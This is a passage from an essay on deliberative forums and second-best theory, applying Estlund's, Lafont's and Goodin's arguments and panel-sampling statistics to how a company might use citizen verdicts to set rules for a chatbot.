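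More generally, if two distortions of *a* and *b* points push in opposite directions, the error is |*a* − *b*|. Removing *b* leaves an error of *a*, which is larger whenever *b* is less than 2*a*. If the distortions push in the same direction, removing either one always reduces the error.

Another economist, Ng, argued that when the best outcome is out of reach, it is generally right to meet whichever of its conditions one can. Lipsey disputes this, but a forum's organisers have a modest reason to follow Ng's advice. Suppose they know that the forceful members shift the vote by 6 points but not in which direction. If the organisers restrain those members, the error is always 8 points. If they don't, it is either 2 or 14, an average of 8. Restraining them therefore avoids the larger error without changing the average.

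*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes second-best theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". Nobody could measure the 8 and 6 points in a real forum, but anyone who claims that a verdict is close to the ideal one also needs to know how large the distortions are and whether they cancel out.

Giving a forum more influence over policy may bring it closer to the ideal in one way while making its reasoning worse. Cohen's ideal participants can act on what they decide, so a promise to adopt its verdict brings an advisory forum closer to the ideal. But there is some evidence, though thin, that forums with more planned impact tended to reason less consistently about complex issues.

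Even without opposing distortions, nearly ideal conditions don't guarantee the verdict that ideal conditions would produce. A briefing could include 29 of 30 relevant arguments and omit the one that would have changed most minds. When opinion is closely divided, a shift of two points can turn a yes into a no.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theory also bears on which abstract principles people should implement, as well as on how to implement them. Alerting the police might be right if officers always responded with restraint, but wrong in the world as it is. The company should therefore ask what ideal deliberators would choose for this world, knowing how police actually behave.

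### Estlund's alternative to mirroring

Estlund would use the ideal as a template for finding where real politics departs from it, and then look for ways to offset the effects, rather than make real politics mirror it.

*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) defends some protest that goes beyond offering reasons as a remedy for "epistemic damage", or damage to a discussion's ability to find good answers. In Estlund's example, rich farm lobbies use campaign funding to win legislators' support for subsidies. If opponents only offer reasons, the money keeps its effect, but protesters who play recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle might offset some of it. The aim is to reach, by different means, the result that ideal deliberation would have produced. The conditions are still not ideal, just as two people who hold guns to each other's heads are not free from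 coercion.

Estlund would not allow the recordings inside the legislature. Strict rules do less harm there, because members can protest elsewhere and the public can see who misbehaves. These are good reasons for a forum to have strict rules too, but they don't show that its verdict is the ideal one. They also depend on people outside being able to challenge what happens inside. If a company sets the question, chooses the experts and publishes only a summary, critics may not learn enough to challenge the process effectively.

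Organisers could also try to offset distortions within the forum, for instance by giving extra time to a group whose opponents have spent heavily on advertising. But they would need to know roughly how much the advertising had shifted opinion. If they guessed wrong, they would add another distortion.

### Repeating the forum

If the procedure determines the answer, parallel forums on the same question should agree. But even perfect forums will sometimes disagree because they have different members, so researchers have to allow for sampling error first.

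Suppose again that 55% of a large public would approve after ideal deliberation, and that a panel of 40 is a truly random sample. The chance that most of its members would vote against, even if they deliberated perfectly, is the chance that 19 or fewer would approve:

Σ (from *k* = 0 to 19) C(40, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(40 − *k*) ≈ 0.21

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 40. There is also about a 10% chance of a tie.

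| Share of the public that would approve | Chance of a majority against in a panel of 40 | Chance of a majority against in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 34% | 10% |
| 55% | 21% | 0.07% |
| 70% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

A small panel is therefore reliable only when informed opinion is lopsided. If informed opinion splits 55 to 45, two panels of 40 that deliberated perfectly would still reach opposite verdicts about 29% of the time, so a single disagreement is weak evidence about the procedure.

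Researchers can learn more by measuring how much the vote shares vary between panels. For perfect panels of 40, the standard deviation would be √(0.55 × 0.45/40), or about 8 percentage points. If ten real panels had a standard deviation of 15 points, sampling alone could not plausibly explain it. The remainder, roughly √(15² − 8²) or 13 points, would come from factors like the moderators, the seating and who spoke first.

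Agreement is harder to interpret. In the example, the slanted briefing alone lowers approval from 55% to 47%. A panel of 40 would still approve the rule by chance about 29% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 would approve it only about 3% of the time. Ten samples of 1,000 with the same briefing would probably all reject the rule, so larger samples and more repetitions would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

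The six American panels on human enhancement shared a briefing and even some online sessions, so their agreement was weak evidence. A better test would give each panel its own team to write the briefing, choose the experts and train the moderators. If the panels then disagreed by more than sampling error could explain, at least some of them would have missed the ideal result. Even if they agreed, they could still share the prejudices of their time, just as independently briefed panels of eighteenth-century slave owners might all have approved of slavery.

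### People who did not deliberate

Suppose the company could show that the forum's verdict was correct. Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that a correct verdict still would not give a panel the authority to bind everyone else. Supporters of powerful panels say that a random panel mirrors the public and that deliberation filters out uninformed opinions. But if deliberation does this, the panel no longer mirrors the public, because its members have changed their minds and other people haven't.

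A non-participant also can't assume she would have joined the majority. The minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, perhaps because its members have different values. Lafont asks why a panel should be made up of ordinary citizens if better reasoning is what entitles it to decide, since experts might reason better still.

Lafont illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A country's lenient sentences work well until an offender on community service commits a horrific crime, and politicians demand harsher punishment. Pettit would give control of sentencing to a commission that includes representatives of the public. Lafont replies that this leaves everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. She argues that most Europeans now reject the death penalty so firmly that politicians could not easily bring it back, and concludes that lasting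 protection comes from persuading the public.

Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that people often defer to others on the basis of their own judgement. Passengers obey the captain of a sinking ship because they can see that an orderly evacuation needs someone to direct it. He applies this to a deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants at first opposed letting parliament choose the president by a two-thirds vote, but came to prefer this to a direct election because only political parties could run a national campaign, so a party politician would probably win. Goodin thinks viewers who saw this on television could reasonably change their minds too.

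Lafont answers such cases by distinguishing several kinds of blind deference. Someone may have good reason to defer to a well-informed panel, but her deference is "politically blind" if she has no reason to expect the panel's decisions to match her own values. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont gives the example of editing the genes of human embryos. A majority might approve because it thinks the technique is harmless, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Someone who adopts the verdict without knowing the majority's reason doesn't know what else she has committed herself to.

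The Australian example is convincing mainly because viewers could learn the participants' reason and judge it for themselves. They would have learned much less from a bare vote count. Organisers could also report how opinions changed among people who started with different views and values, so that readers could see where people like them ended up. Goodin also says his argument gives no grounds for demanding deference from people who don't accept it. It therefore supports users who choose to trust a panel, but not a company that imposes the panel's verdict on everyone else.

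Others have proposed involving more people. According to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, an overview of responses to Lafont's book of that name, Fishkin suggests a national holiday on which many panels deliberate at once. Mark Warren would hold panels on many subjects, so that people could follow the ones they care about and trust the rest. A national holiday would answer much of Lafont's objection within one country, but a chatbot may have users in a hundred countries.

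### Four uses of a verdict

Whether a norm is correct and whether anyone had the authority to adopt it are separate questions. Trejo-Mathys writes in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that Estlund accepts that some people know political truths better than others, but denies that this entitles them to make the law. Lafont holds that a substantively incorrect decision may still be legitimate. A company that relies on a forum therefore has to answer both questions, and how much it must show depends on how it uses the verdict.

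| Use | What it requires for correctness | What it requires for legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| As the answer | The forum's result matches the ideal one, and the sample is large enough | The people bound by the rule have authorised the forum to decide |
| As evidence | The forum approves justified norms more often than unjustified ones | Someone with the authority to decide does so and gives reasons |
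| As a veto | The forum can recognise bad rules, and blocking a rule does less harm than adopting a bad one | The people most at risk have a real say, and others can challenge a refusal |
| As a revisable mandate | People can detect mistakes and correct them in time | An authorised body grants the mandate for a fixed term, and the people affected can reopen the question |

Treating the verdict as *the answer* requires the most justification. The company would need every premise of the original argument, including the doubtful one that nearly ideal conditions produce nearly ideal results, and would still have to meet Lafont's objection. She also warns that most evidence that panel members behave responsibly comes from advisory panels. Members with real power and nobody to answer to might behave differently.

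A verdict can be useful *evidence* even if the forum is often wrong. Suppose a forum approves 70% of justified rules and 40% of unjustified ones. If the company initially thought a rule had a 50% chance of being justified, approval should raise its estimate to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. Approval by a second, independent forum would raise it to 75%, but approval by a forum that received the same slanted briefing as the first might add almost nothing. Nobody knows these rates for real forums, so the company would have to estimate them from how well the forum met each condition.

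Most of the uses Lafont recommends treat verdicts as evidence for public debate. If a panel disagrees with the majority of the public, a minority can cite the panel's verdict to ask the majority to reconsider. If the panel and the public agree but the government does something else, citizens can demand an explanation. If the public has no opinion, the panel can point out what is at stake. This last use suits many rules for AI, which most people have never considered.

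A *veto* is less demanding for the forum than choosing a rule, since members may recognise an unacceptable rule without agreeing on the best one. But if the panel blocks the chatbot from alerting the police, someone whom a warning would have protected may get hurt. The company must also accept a refusal instead of trying again with new panels. If only 45% of the public would approve a rule after ideal deliberation, a panel of 40 that deliberated perfectly would still approve it about 21% of the time. With five separate panels, the chance that at least one would approve it is about 70%.

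Under a *revisable mandate*, the company would adopt the rule for, say, a year, publish what happened and let a new forum reconsider it. A wrong verdict then does less damage, but only if someone notices the mistake. The company could count false alarms, but not the users who stopped confiding in the chatbot because they feared the police. It could retrain the chatbot but couldn't undo a wrongful arrest. If nobody could correct an AI system later, the forum's verdict would in effect be final, even under a revisable mandate.
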